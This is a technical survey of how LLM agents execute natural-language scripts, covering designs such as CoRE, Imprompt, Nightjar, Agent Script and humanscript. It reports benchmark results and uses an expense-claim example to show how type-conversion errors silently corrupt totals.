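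Longer tasks remained difficult for some agents that did well on AndroidWorld. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) lists a model that scored 76.7 percent there but 39.7 percent on MobileWorld, a newer benchmark with longer tasks that span several apps. By July 2026, however, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) had reported a score of 82.1 percent on the MobileWorld tasks that an agent performs through the screen alone.

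Newer models may also need less help noticing their own mistakes. Lim and colleagues replayed 80 recorded runs up to the first error, then let other agents continue without telling them that anything was wrong. Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 27.5 percent of the tasks on its own and 67.5 percent inside MobileRun, a framework that reassesses the situation and replans. The newer Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 53.8 percent without the framework. Removing AgentProg's beliefs might therefore hurt performance less with a current model than it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but checking for mistakes probably still helps.

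### Choosing from a list of next steps

CoRE, the 2024 system from Xu and colleagues, gives the model less control over the order of the steps. The writer states for every step which steps may follow it. Each step has a name, a type, an instruction and a list of successors, with three colons between them. In this format, the expense script could look like this:

```
Step 1:::process:::Read the claims and set the total to 0.:::Step 2
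Step 2:::decision:::Is there a claim left to handle?:::yes: Step 3, no: Step 6
Step 3:::decision:::Is it late, or over 100 without a receipt?:::yes: Step 4, no: Step 5
Step 4:::process:::Ask the manager about the claim.:::Step 2
Step 5:::process:::Approve the claim and add its amount to the total.:::Step 2
Step 6:::terminal:::Report the approved total.:::
```

A process step has one successor, a decision step has several, and a terminal step ends the run. Loops need no special notation, because steps 4 and 5 lead back to step 2.

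Before CoRE builds the prompt for a step, it searches its memory for earlier results relevant to that step. At the end of the step, it uses the list of successors to determine which step comes next. The model has no choice to make after a process step, but at a decision step it judges which of the listed conditions holds.

Xu and colleagues tested CoRE on OpenAGI, a benchmark whose tasks produce text or images. They compared CoRE with asking the model directly, asking it to reason step by step, and showing it a few examples first. The scores measure how similar the output is to the expected result, so they aren't success rates.

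| Method | GPT-4: score | GPT-4: valid plans (%) | Mixtral: score | Mixtral: valid plans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.238 | 53.9 | 0.121 | 23.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.336 | 60.0 | 0.174 | 38.5 |
| A few examples | 0.539 | 83.1 | 0.189 | 46.2 |
| CoRE | 0.574 | 92.3 | 0.248 | 56.9 |

CoRE had the best average with both GPT-4 and Mixtral, though prompting with a few examples worked better on one of the three task types with GPT-4 and on two with Mixtral. But people wrote the CoRE programs by hand, while the other methods left the planning to the model, so the results may mostly show that a human plan helps. The model running the program also mattered a lot, since CoRE's average with Mixtral was less than half its average with GPT-4. Both models are now long out of date.

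Listing the successors rules out some errors. After step 5, the run can only go to step 2, so the model cannot skip straight to the final report. But at step 2, the model can still wrongly conclude that no claims are left. If this happens after claim B, the agent reports the correct total of 195 without having looked at C, D or E.

A model that tracks its own place in the script, as in Cognitive BASIC, can jump from any line to any other, and no outside program will stop it. In AgentProg, the model cannot jump to an arbitrary line, but it can still leave a loop early or move on from a line before the work is done.

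More freedom makes it easier to recover from surprises. The CoRE program above has no step for when the message to the manager fails to send, so the writer would have to add one. AgentProg can stay on the line and try another way, but it cannot go back to an earlier line. If a crash destroys earlier work, the model has to redo it while the counter stays where it is, so the counter no longer matches what the agent is doing.

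Neither paper compares the two designs on the same tasks. Listed successors suit the expense script well, because the company knows in advance what may happen to a claim. They suit operating an unfamiliar app less well, because the writer can't foresee every screen. In both cases, following the steps in the right order doesn't guarantee that each one is carried out. A run can go through step 4 for claim D and move on to the correct next step without having sent the manager anything.

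## Dividing the work between the model and ordinary code

AgentProg and CoRE call the model at every step and leave some of the bookkeeping to a host program. This is one of four common ways to run a script like the one for expense claims. The four ways differ in where they store {total}, what evaluates the condition in line 4, and cost.

| Arrangement | Where {total} is | What settles line 4 | Main cost |
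|---|---|---|---|
| Whole script in one prompt | in the model's own text | the model | no outside check on lost values or skipped lines |
| One model call per step | in the host program | the model answers, and the host program follows the matching branch | someone has to build the host program, and long scripts need many calls |
| Prompts inside an ordinary program | in the program | code, which may test an answer from the model | a programmer has to write the program |
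| English translated into code once | in the generated code | code | the code can't adapt to wording that the translation didn't foresee |

Putting the whole script in one prompt takes the least preparation. Mowzoon and Faustini's *LLMScript* provides a short definition that a user pastes into a chatbot, followed by a script in a language based on JavaScript. The variables, loops and branches then exist only in what the model writes. One example script computes the twentieth Fibonacci number with a recursive function. An ordinary interpreter would make 21,891 calls to reach the answer, 6765. A chatbot that prints 6765 has more likely recalled a well-known number than made all those calls, so the correct answer doesn't show that it executed the script.

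A host program can stop the model from jumping ahead by giving it one step at a time. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), a server sends the model an instruction and waits for the output before sending the next. *Beyond IVR* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose host program also replaces the prompt and the available tools at every step. With this design, the model couldn't approve anything at line 5 of the expense script, because it wouldn't have the tool for approving claims at that step.

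### Imprompt: one program, two ways to run it

Imprompt, the language from Wu, Yang and Murali, can run the same program either as one prompt or as a series of calls. It has three commands for dealing with the model (`reason`, `as` and `get`) and one for output (`say`). All four appear in this fragment for a late claim:

```
let late = reason "Was {claim} submitted late?" as Bool
if late {
    get days: Number from "The claim was {days} days late."
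    say "Refer to the manager, {days} days late."
} else {
    say "Approve."
}
```

The command `reason` gives the model a task and returns its answer, and `as` has the model express that answer as a value of a given type, such as true or false. `get` has the model fill a gap in a sentence, and the program stores the missing part under a name. `say` outputs text. The programmer has to define the type Number by giving a pattern that the answer must match.

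A *compiler* translates a program into a form that a machine can run. Imprompt's one-shot compiler turns the whole program into a single prompt, with tags around each condition and branch. It also works out which final answers the program could produce and uses constrained decoding to exclude all others. For the fragment above, the model can answer only "Approve." or "Refer to the manager, N days late.", where N is a number, but nothing outside the model checks that it picked the right answer.

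The stepwise compiler produces a list of small instructions for a host program. The host program sends the first question to the model, stores the answer as `late` and evaluates the `if` itself. If the claim is on time, the model never receives the question about days. Earlier questions stay in the prompt, though, so the order of two questions can affect the answers. An "and" between two conditions might therefore give a different result if the writer swaps them.

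Python has rules for what each line does, and a compiler that departs from them has a bug. Language models have no fixed set of instructions on which to base such rules, so Wu and colleagues count anything a compiled program does as acceptable behaviour for that program, and conclude that "every compiler defines a semantics". By this definition, neither of the two compilers would be at fault if the one-shot version approved claim D and the stepwise version referred it to the manager. Later in the paper, they also write that a program has a single intended meaning, which each compiler approximates. This is closer to what the company needs, but it requires a standard from outside the language, such as the expected total of 195.

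### Tests on small models

To compare the compilers, Wu and colleagues wrote rules from nine sections of US tax law as Imprompt functions. They then ran 276 yes/no cases from SARA, a set of test questions about those rules, on three models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For the plain-English version, they gave the model the text of the law and the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

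| Model | Plain English | One-shot | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 49.3 | 54.3 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 58.3 |

Stepwise execution was best with every model, but most of these scores are close to chance. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) includes two cases for each rule, one where it applies and one where it doesn't, so half the correct answers are yes and guessing would score about 50 percent. Guessing on 276 cases would usually score between 44 and 56 percent. Llama's three scores are well inside that range, and only the stepwise scores of Phi and Gemma are clearly above it. Phi's gain over plain English is 28 cases, which is hard to attribute to luck, but Gemma's is only six.

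The models' weakness also limits what can be concluded about the compilers from the test. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023), GPT-3, a much larger but now old model, answered 71 of 100 SARA cases correctly with its best prompt. Also, 110 of the 276 cases needed another model call after the Imprompt function had finished, for instance to turn an amount of money into a yes or no. Some of the stepwise errors may come from that last call.

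Holzenberger and colleagues translated the rules and the facts by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and their program answered every case correctly. Since ordinary code can handle the translated cases, most of the difficulty is in reading the English. The researchers warn that this kind of translation takes experts and that a small mistake in it can be catastrophic.

Although its host program makes several short calls to the model, the stepwise version also used fewer tokens. Its median was roughly 340 to 370 tokens per case, compared with 1,200 to 1,500 for the one-shot version, whose prompt includes every function that the program might call. The stepwise version was also faster, with a median time of at most a third of a second per case.

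The second case study had 67 tests of five short text tasks, such as extracting names or adding HTML tags to a paragraph. GPT-5.4 judged the answers. These are the overall percentages for the two larger models, with the one-shot figures calculated from the scores for each task:

| Version | Phi 3.5 Mini | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 38.8 | 74.6 |
| One-shot | 34.3 | 44.8 |
| One-shot without output constraints | 40.3 | 38.8 |
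| Stepwise | 79.1 | 70.1 |

Stepwise execution doubled Phi's score, but with Gemma it did slightly worse than plain English. The HTML task accounts for much of this difference, because Phi solved 94 percent of it stepwise and Gemma only 28 percent. Llama, the smallest model, solved 4 of the 67 tests stepwise and did better in plain English.

Removing the output constraints also had mixed effects. On the tax cases, the one-shot version became much less accurate without them. On the text tasks, Wu and colleagues report that constraints helped in most cases, but in their results, removing them lowered the score in only seven of the 15 combinations of model and task, left it unchanged in four and raised it in four. One possible reason for the gains is that a constraint on the whole answer leaves the model no room to write down intermediate steps.

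### Whole procedures and stronger models

Stronger models may not need the host program to guide them through a procedure. In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) gave a model an entire procedure in one prompt. They compared this with the same model under LangGraph, a framework in which outside code tracks the state and adds instructions at every turn. They ran 200 conversations per procedure with each version, and a language model then judged the conversations.

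| Procedure | Steps | Failed under LangGraph (%) | Failed with everything in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 24 | 11.5 |
| Technical support for Zoom | 14 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 17 | 5 |

Dennis and colleagues conclude that outside control may have been necessary for earlier models but no longer is for conversations of this kind. The result counts against adding a host program merely to remind the model what comes next. It is weaker evidence against using one to add up amounts, because a good conversation and an exact total are different goals. If the company paid claims automatically, a failure rate of one in twenty conversations would still be high.

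In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied a similar choice for longer tasks. An agent's *harness* is everything around the model that controls what it receives, which tools it may use, how it recovers from errors and when it stops. They took three harnesses written in code and described the policy of each in a short English document. They first gave each document to an agent as an ordinary prompt. They also ran each one through a *runtime*, a shared system for executing such documents, in which a parent agent followed the document and passed the work to child agents. All runs used GPT-5.4 mini.

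| Benchmark | Original code (%) | English as a prompt (%) | English through the runtime (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 36.0 | 57.3 | 53.9 |
| OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) | 47.1 | 47.9 | 46.3 |

The large gap on Terminal-Bench comes mostly from a rule in the code harness that suited one model but not another, rather than from English as such. The harness came from work with Claude Opus 4.6 and required the agent to make two tool calls to confirm that it had finished. GPT-5.4 mini often replied "DONE" without making the second call, so the code sent it back to work. Of 89 runs, 66 ended in a timeout, including 21 that had already solved the task. An English instruction to stop when the task is complete allows either way of confirming.

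The runtime scored below the plain prompt on all three benchmarks, though the difference on Terminal-Bench was only three tasks. One likely cause is that information is lost when a parent agent hands work to a child. Pan and colleagues measured how much arrived as 0.32 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.55 on Terminal-Bench, where 1 means that everything did. The plain prompt scored 1 because it needs no handoffs. In the expense script, a parent agent could pass claim C to a child without mentioning the missing receipt. The child could then approve the claim, which would make the total 1,395.

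Writing information to files may reduce such losses. When Pan and colleagues added an instruction to keep the task's state in files, the runtime's score rose from 73.0 to 75.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 44.4 to 58.3 percent on OSWorld. The OSWorld scores are consistent with a sample of only 36 tasks, so the gain there would be five tasks.

English also made the policies much shorter. The harness for SWE-bench Verified shrank from about 60,000 tokens of code to 2,900 tokens of English. But the code also contains the machinery for running tools and reading their results, which the English version gets from the agent software underneath. Pan and colleagues don't propose to replace that machinery, and they recommend English for roles, stages and recovery plans, and code for tests, permissions and anything else that must be exact.

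### Prompts inside a Python program

A programmer can also start from ordinary code and call the model only where the program needs it. The programmer then usually has to copy values into the prompt as text and convert the answer back. Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, built Nightjar to remove this work. A Nightjar prompt can read and change Python variables, and even exit a loop, by sending requests to the system.

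Their example program answers questions about which research papers cite each other. A loop waits for the user to type something and stores it in the variable `query`. The prompt inside the loop tells the model to carry out `<query>`, save its reply as `<:response>`, and break out of the loop if the user wants to stop. If the user types "Exit, please.", the following happens:

1. Python reaches the prompt and hands control to the model.
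2. The model sends the request Lookup to get the value of `query`.
3. Nightjar checks that the prompt mentions `<query>`, then returns "Exit, please."
4. The model sends the request Goto with the destination `break`.
5. Nightjar accepts this destination because the prompt is inside a loop. Python leaves the loop, and the model doesn't get control back.

The model gets an error message if it requests a variable that the prompt doesn't mention, or if it tries to finish normally without having set `response`. A model that requested {totl} in the expense script would therefore get an error instead of inventing a value. These checks cover names and destinations but not values, so a model with permission to write to {total} could still put 275 there.

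Cheng and colleagues tested Nightjar on 25 programs of their own, some adapted from the documentation of other tools. They ran each program five times with two models from 2025 and compared it with a version that used hand-written connecting code.

| Version | Claude Sonnet 4: checks passed (%) | Time (s) | GPT-4.1: checks passed (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected by hand | 78 | 8.0 | 74 | 4.5 |
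| Nightjar, basic requests only | 60 | 55.6 | 61 | 39.0 |
| Nightjar, full version | 85 | 25.9 | 78 | 19.6 |

The programs also became shorter, from 42 lines on average to 25. In exchange, they took three to four times as long to run.

Another drawback of the full version is that its requests are harder to check. It replaces simple requests such as Lookup with requests to run any Python code, which lets it handle more tasks. A system can easily check a variable's name against a list, but not what arbitrary code will do. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Nightjar's safety mechanisms are incomplete.

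Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how the programs divide the work. In the example with research papers, Nightjar passed 83 percent of the checks and the version connected by hand passed 33 percent. To add one citation, the hand-connected version had the model write out the whole updated network, and the model could make a mistake in any entry. With Nightjar, the model changed only one entry. A programmer could get much of the same benefit without Nightjar by asking the model for only the change. In the expense script, the model should likewise return a verdict on one claim rather than a new copy of the table.

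Other systems divide the work by whole steps. In *LLM-as-Code*, code determines when the program calls the model, but within a step the model may use any tool or start another function that makes model calls. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSPEX*, object that workflows written in Python are hard to maintain and change, so they write the steps, branches and loops in a separate language. A host program keeps the state and can save checkpoints.

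### Agent Script: code and prompt side by side

The software company Salesforce offers a commercial language of this kind, Agent Script, for the agents on its Agentforce platform. The notation shows which instructions go to the model. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics*, an arrow (->) introduces logic that runs the same way every time, and a vertical bar (|) introduces text for the model. A fragment for late claims could look like this:

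```
instructions: ->
   if @variables.is_late == True:
      run @actions.ask_manager
         with claim_id=@variables.claim_id
      | Tell the employee that the manager will decide.
   else:
      | Thank the employee for submitting on time.
```

For claim D, Agentforce finds that `is_late` is true, contacts the manager and adds the sentence about the manager to the prompt. The model plays no part in the decision and never receives the other sentence. It only words the reply to the employee. Leaving out text that doesn't apply may also improve accuracy, since Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* says shorter instructions generally give more reliable results.

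The order of execution can surprise a writer who reads the script from top to bottom. As Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control* explains, Agentforce goes through all the lines first and only then sends the finished prompt to the model. Suppose a script contains these lines:

```
| Decide whether the excuse is acceptable and record your decision.
if @variables.acceptable == True:
   run @actions.approve
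```

The `if` runs before the model has received the instruction above it, so it tests whatever value `acceptable` already had. The script would be valid and could finish without an error, but it could use an old decision to approve a claim.

The natural place for such a test is a block called `after_reasoning`. *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026) says this block runs after the model finishes its response. But the worked example in Salesforce's page on the flow of control lists the block just before the prompt goes to the model, so it is worth testing the order before depending on it.

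Agent Script also lets the writer decide how much choice the model has over an action. The command `run` always carries out the action when execution reaches that line. If the writer lists the action as a tool instead, the model decides whether to use it. The writer can also put three dots in place of an input, as in `amount=...`, to have the model find the value in the conversation. Even an exact comparison of that amount with 100 can then give the wrong result, because the model may have picked the wrong figure from an email that mentions several.

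As of February 2026, the language could add and subtract but not multiply or divide, and it had no `else if`. Shrivastava advises writers to leave more complex calculations to other Salesforce tools. The expense script only adds and compares, so these limits don't affect it.

### Translating the script once

The remaining arrangement uses the model only before the run. Childs's *A truly natural scripting language* presents humanscript, a tool that translates English into commands for bash, a program that runs typed commands. His example script sorts a folder of screenshots, and its main instruction is to "move each file into a subdirectory in the format year-month".

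On the first run, the model translates the script into a bash program, which humanscript stores. Later runs use the stored program, so they start immediately and don't call the model. A setting makes the model translate the script again, which usually produces slightly different code.

Translating the script into code settles questions that the English leaves open. Childs describes the script as sorting screenshots by the month the user took them, but the script doesn't specify which date to use. The generated code uses each file's last-modified date, so a screenshot taken in May and cropped in June would end up in the June folder. A person who reads the code can find and correct this.

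It is better to read the code before its first run. By default, humanscript executes each line as soon as the model has written it, so a script may have moved files before the model makes a mistake further down. Childs recommends turning execution off at first, and mentions having had to restore his own system. A later tool, *llmscript* (2025), tests the shell programs it writes, though its documentation warns that these programs might erase the user's drive.

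Translating a script into code saves tokens when the script runs often. In *Compiled AI* (2026), generating the code for a workflow took 9,600 tokens once, while asking a model directly took 552 tokens per transaction, so the code used fewer tokens overall after about 17 transactions. At five claims a month, the company would reach that number in the fourth month. The method completed 384 of 400 tasks, and all 16 failures occurred while it was generating the code. Failures at that stage are easy to notice, unlike a misreading in code that runs.

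Generated code also needs an environment to run in. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) points out that installing the programming language and any required libraries can be difficult inside a large company. In its system, the model instead writes a list of browser actions, which a small engine carries out without the model.

### Sorting the lines of the expense script

A writer doesn't have to choose one arrangement for a whole script. In RunAgent, the system from Srivastava and colleagues, the interpreter picks code or the model separately for each step. A person can do the same in advance, line by line:

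1. Ask whether two careful people with the same data could disagree about the result. If they couldn't, give the line to code.
2. If only part of a line needs judgement, split it, and give the model just that part.
3. Let the model choose from a few fixed answers, including "unclear", and store the answer under a name.
4. Have code carry out any action that moves money or contacts someone, and record that it did.

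Applied to the nine lines, this gives the following division:

| Lines | For code | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: read the table, set {total}, go through the claims | everything | nothing |
| 4: test the claim | compare the amount with 100, look up the receipt, combine the results | judge whether the claim is late, if the wording varies |
| 5: ask the manager | send the message and record it | write the message |
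| 6–8: otherwise approve the claim and add its amount | everything | nothing |
| 9: report the total | everything | nothing |

The result is close to an ordinary program. In outline:

```
total = 0
for claim in claims:
    late = ask_model("Was this claim late?", claim.submitted,
                     answers=["yes", "no", "unclear"])
    amount = to_number(claim.amount)    # None if there is no number
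    if late == "yes":
        ask_manager(claim)
    elif late == "unclear" or amount is None:
        report(claim)
    elif amount > 100 and claim.receipt == "no":
        ask_manager(claim)
    else:
        approve(claim)
        total = total + amount
```

The programmer still has to write functions such as `to_number`, which must accept "1,200" with its comma. If these functions work and the model judges lateness correctly, A and B are approved, C and D go to the manager, the program reports E, and the total is 195.

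For the five rows in the table, code can test lateness too, so the model would only need to write to the manager. Calling the model to test lateness becomes worthwhile when employees describe the timing in their own words, as in "sent it the day after I got back". If the model then wrongly judged claim D to be on time, the total would be 275, and the stored value of `late` would show where the error came from.

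## Values and types: when a wrong conversion raises no error

In the Python outline for the expense claims, the function `to_number` converts each amount, and its author has to decide what a comma means and how to handle "N/A". The nine-line script leaves both decisions to the agent. During the run, the agent has to recognize that the text "1,200" stands for a number (*type inference*) and then convert it to that number (*coercion*).

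Semantic Task Program lets the agent either make a "reasonable" conversion or report the problem. Tian and colleagues' only example of a conversion is the text "123", which has one obvious reading. If the text is "N/A", which has no obvious reading, an agent could turn it into 0, because a claim without an amount adds nothing to the sum, or report it, because nobody knows what the employee spent. Both choices follow the rule, so the script's author can't tell which one the agent will make, and it may choose differently on the next run.

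In Tian and colleagues' own example of a condition, the script prompts for the user's age, converts the reply to a number on a separate line and only then compares it with 18, instead of relying on automatic conversion. It has no line to handle a reply like "rather not say".

Reporting a problem with a value doesn't always keep that value out of the result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents with tools that could return a wrong result without an error. When a monitor attached a warning to a suspicious count, the agents still gave that count as their answer in 64.4 percent of the runs. A script should therefore also specify what happens after the report, such as leaving the claim out of the total.

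### Where a value changes type

An agent may convert a value when it reads a file, makes a comparison, does a calculation, calls a tool or inserts the value into text. The conversion rules can differ at each point.

A CSV file like `claims.csv` contains only text, so the type of each column depends on the program that opens it. In AgentProg's run with the three contacts, the script put each phone number in quotation marks, so Python stored it as text, even though the property is named "number". An agent that inferred the type from the name would have lost the leading plus sign.

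Programming languages differ in how they compare text with numbers. Python stops with an error if a program checks whether the text "1,200" is greater than the number 100. In JavaScript, the same comparison returns "false" because the comma prevents the text from being converted to a number. If both values are text, both languages compare them character by character. "95" is then greater than "100" because 9 comes after 1, and "1,200" is less than "100" because a comma comes before 0. Someone who reads `if {amount} > 100` in a script can't tell which of these rules applies.

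Answers from a language model cause similar trouble when a program inserts them into a database query. In an example from *Play by the Type Rules* (2025), a query checks whether the model's answer is greater than a player's age. SQLite, a common database program, automatically converts the text "40" to a number. It can't convert "The answer is 40.", so that remains text. SQLite ranks any text above any number, so the comparison is true whatever the player's age.

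A value can also change after the model has written it correctly, because several programs may read and rewrite a command before it runs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 commands that coding agents had run on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0 percent of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error 80.7 percent of the time. Some other tools removed quotation marks, so that `console.log("test")` arrived as `console.log(test)`, which turns text into a variable name. These changes would not affect a plain amount like 1200 in an expense claim, but they might corrupt a file path.

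### The expense claims with wrong conversions

The table shows what several conversion errors do to the expense run if everything else goes right.

| What the agent does | Wrong decision | Total |
|---|---|---|
| reads "1,200" as 1.2 | approves C | 196.2 |
| stops reading "1,200" at the comma and gets 1 | approves C | 196 |
| treats the text "no" in the receipt column as true | approves C | 1,395 |
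| turns "N/A" into 0 | approves E | 195 |
| fails to convert "N/A" and reuses D's amount | approves E | 275 |

In the first row, 1.2 isn't over 100, so the missing receipt no longer matters. Line 7 approves claim C, and line 8 adds 1.2 to the total. The company could lose more than that total, because line 7 approves the claim as it stands in the table. If the accounts department pays the amount in the table, the employee gets 1,200.

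The "no" error could come from the Python that AgentProg's model might write for line 4, which tests `not has_receipt`. Python treats any non-empty text as true. If `has_receipt` contains the text "no", then `not has_receipt` is false, and the agent approves claim C as if it had a receipt.

If "N/A" becomes 0, the agent approves claim E, but the total is still 195, so someone who checks only the total would think the run was correct. The number of approved claims would reveal the error, since it would be three instead of two. A total of 275 shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the error, because approving D would give the same total.

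A current model would probably read "1,200" correctly in an English file. It is more likely to misread the same amount in a file from a German office, where people write it as "1.200". Python's `float()` rejects "1,200" with an error, but it accepts "1.200" and returns 1.2.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a scoring program that removed commas from Greek answers before converting the answers to numbers. Greek uses a comma for decimals and a point to separate thousands, so the program read 114.200 (114,200 in English notation) as 114.2 and marked a correct answer wrong. It would also have turned 3,5 (three and a half) into 35. The error affected five of 1,100 answers, and the researchers noticed it only when they checked the code for another purpose.

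Language models are also trained on some number formats more than others. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, compared six ways of writing the same number, including 922,436.38, 922.436,38 and the Indian 9,22,436.38. The first format accounted for 63 percent of the formatted numbers they counted in training data, and the second for under 7 percent. The models they tested were less accurate at arithmetic when the numbers were in a rarer format.

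Stating the convention can help. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) tested how well five models adapted numbers, dates and times between English and German. Accuracy improved when the prompt contained the rules. The expense script can state its convention in one line: "In this file, commas separate thousands and points mark decimals."

### Other values that convert too easily

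Numbers with commas are only one case. These values also have a plausible wrong conversion:

| Value in the data | Possible conversion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "020 7946 0018", a phone number | 2079460018 | the leading zero disappears and the message may not arrive |
| "0042", an employee code | 42 | the code matches nobody, or someone else |
| "03/04/2026", a date | 3 April or 4 March | a late claim may count as on time |
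| "€80" in a list of dollar amounts | 80 | the total mixes euros and dollars |
| "NO", the country code for Norway | false | the country is lost |
| one late claim, where a loop expects a list | the claim itself, not a list of one | Python loops through the claim's property names |

Swapping the day and month in a date raises an error only on some days. A program that expects the month first will reject 25/04/2026, since there is no month 25. But on 132 days of the year, the swap gives a different valid date. A test with a claim from 3 April might therefore miss a problem that a claim from late April would reveal.

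Such errors can become common in spreadsheets. Excel used to turn the gene name SEPT2 into 2 September when someone entered it. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) found such errors in about a fifth of the papers that came with Excel gene lists. Abeysooriya and colleagues repeated the count on a larger set of papers in 2021 and found errors in 31 percent. By then, the committee that names human genes had renamed some of them to avoid the problem, including SEPT2, which became SEPTIN2.

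These percentages show that experts can publish wrong values for years without noticing, but we can't use them to predict how often an agent will make a conversion error. Spreadsheet errors are also easier to find than a language model's, because the program converts the same name the same way every time and a reader can search for dates in a column of genes. A language model may convert one row correctly and the next one wrongly.

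### Wrong types and wrong values

A type check catches only some wrong values. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks about Australia and the tool needs a region abbreviation. If the model enters "Australia", the call fails because the format is wrong. If it enters "US", the call succeeds but returns information about the wrong country.

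Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, counted both kinds of error in 18 open-weight models, with 750 tool calls per model. These are the percentages for three of them:

| Model | Correct | Wrong value | Wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.1 | 7.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| watt-tool-70B | 91.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

Wrong types were a major problem only for weak models such as Llama-3.1-8B. For each of the 15 models that got more than 80 percent of the calls right, wrong values of the correct type were more common than wrong types. Yeats and colleagues point out that standard logs may not record such errors. The tasks were short and had clear instructions, so error rates may be higher in real work, although the best current models are stronger than those tested.

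*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) reports a similar pattern in test scenarios written by a small Gemini model. Wrong values were the most common fault in the tool arguments, by a factor of four to five. Language models judged the scenarios, but two models from different companies agreed on this point.

Models also make many such errors when they extract data from documents. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a text, a question and a *schema*, which lists the fields the answer must contain and their types. On ordinary texts, 99.9 percent of GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema, but only 82.5 percent of the values were correct, and fewer than half of the answers had every value right. In one meeting transcript, a product's target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". This answer has the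 right type and looks plausible, so only a comparison with the transcript reveals the mistake.

The highest scores among the 21 models were 83.0 percent of values correct on ordinary texts, 67.2 percent on text from scanned documents and 23.7 percent on meeting transcripts. The scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "American", and so does a list in a different order. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning wherever they could. A clean table like the one for the expense claims should be much easier, but amounts taken from scanned receipts could have error rates closer to those for scanned documents.

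The answer keys of such benchmarks may contain mistakes too. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) found major errors in the answer keys of existing datasets. Singh and colleagues estimated that about 3 percent of the text records in their own benchmark still contained errors after review.

A count of zero type errors can also mislead. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) recorded no type errors in 3,997 answers from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, but its validator, a Python library called Pydantic, was in a mode that converts types where it can. In this mode, Pydantic accepts the text "3" in a number field and turns it into 3, so a model could return the wrong type without it being counted as an error. In a true-or-false field, Pydantic turns "no" into false, whereas plain Python treats the same text as true.

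Verma also describes an answer that was faithful to its source but failed the check. The schema required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter, and a GPT-5.6 model had to write an identifier for an entity whose name was a street address. It returned `888_7th_avenue`, which the validator rejected. An identifier like `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the task included no instruction to choose it.

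### Hints, explicit conversion and allowed values

The easiest remedy is a type hint. In the database example, a developer can add "Return type: int" to the prompt to request a plain "40", which SQLite can convert. The hint doesn't guarantee that the model will comply, though, and it doesn't help if the number itself is wrong.

A wrong hint may be worse than none. When Xiong and colleagues changed the types in a tool's documentation to incorrect ones, 46 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's test cases contained a value that did not match the task, compared with 19 percent when they removed the descriptions instead. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and some of the 46 percent may be calls that followed the wrong type. Still, a model that followed the hint "employee code (number)" would convert "0042" to 42.

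An explicit conversion with an "if the conversion fails" branch helps with claim E only if the agent treats the conversion as failed. An agent that turns "N/A" into 0 would treat it as successful. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) uses a clearer instruction than "reasonable". Its prompt tells the model to convert text, dates and units as needed, and to return a failure message if a conversion is impossible. The model still has to judge what is impossible, so a script for expenses should include the rule that a missing amount never counts as 0.

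Ordinary code can settle the question for good. This version of `to_number` accepts only amounts in the expected format:

```
import re
from decimal import Decimal

def to_number(text):
    pattern = r"([0-9]+|[0-9]{1,3}(,[0-9]{3})+)(\.[0-9]{2})?"
    if re.fullmatch(pattern, text.strip()):
        return Decimal(text.strip().replace(",", ""))
    return None
```

The pattern allows commas only between groups of three digits, and a decimal point only if exactly two digits follow. The function accepts "95", "1,200" and "1,200.50". It returns `None` for "N/A", "€80", "3,5" and "1.200", so that a person can decide what they mean. It would still misread "1,200" in a file where the comma marks decimals and amounts have three decimal places, because both meanings are written the same way.

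For values that aren't numbers, a list of allowed answers often works better than a type. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested models on tools that accept only certain words for a parameter but give no error for others. For one parameter, the tool's description mentioned only some of the allowed words, and all 88 calls failed silently. With the complete list in the tool's schema, none of 89 calls did. Across all the parameters, models chose a word outside the list in only three of 395 calls. The fixed answers for lateness in the Python outline likewise prevent an answer like "a bit late", but the model can still answer "no" for claim D.

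### Typed answers and what they guarantee

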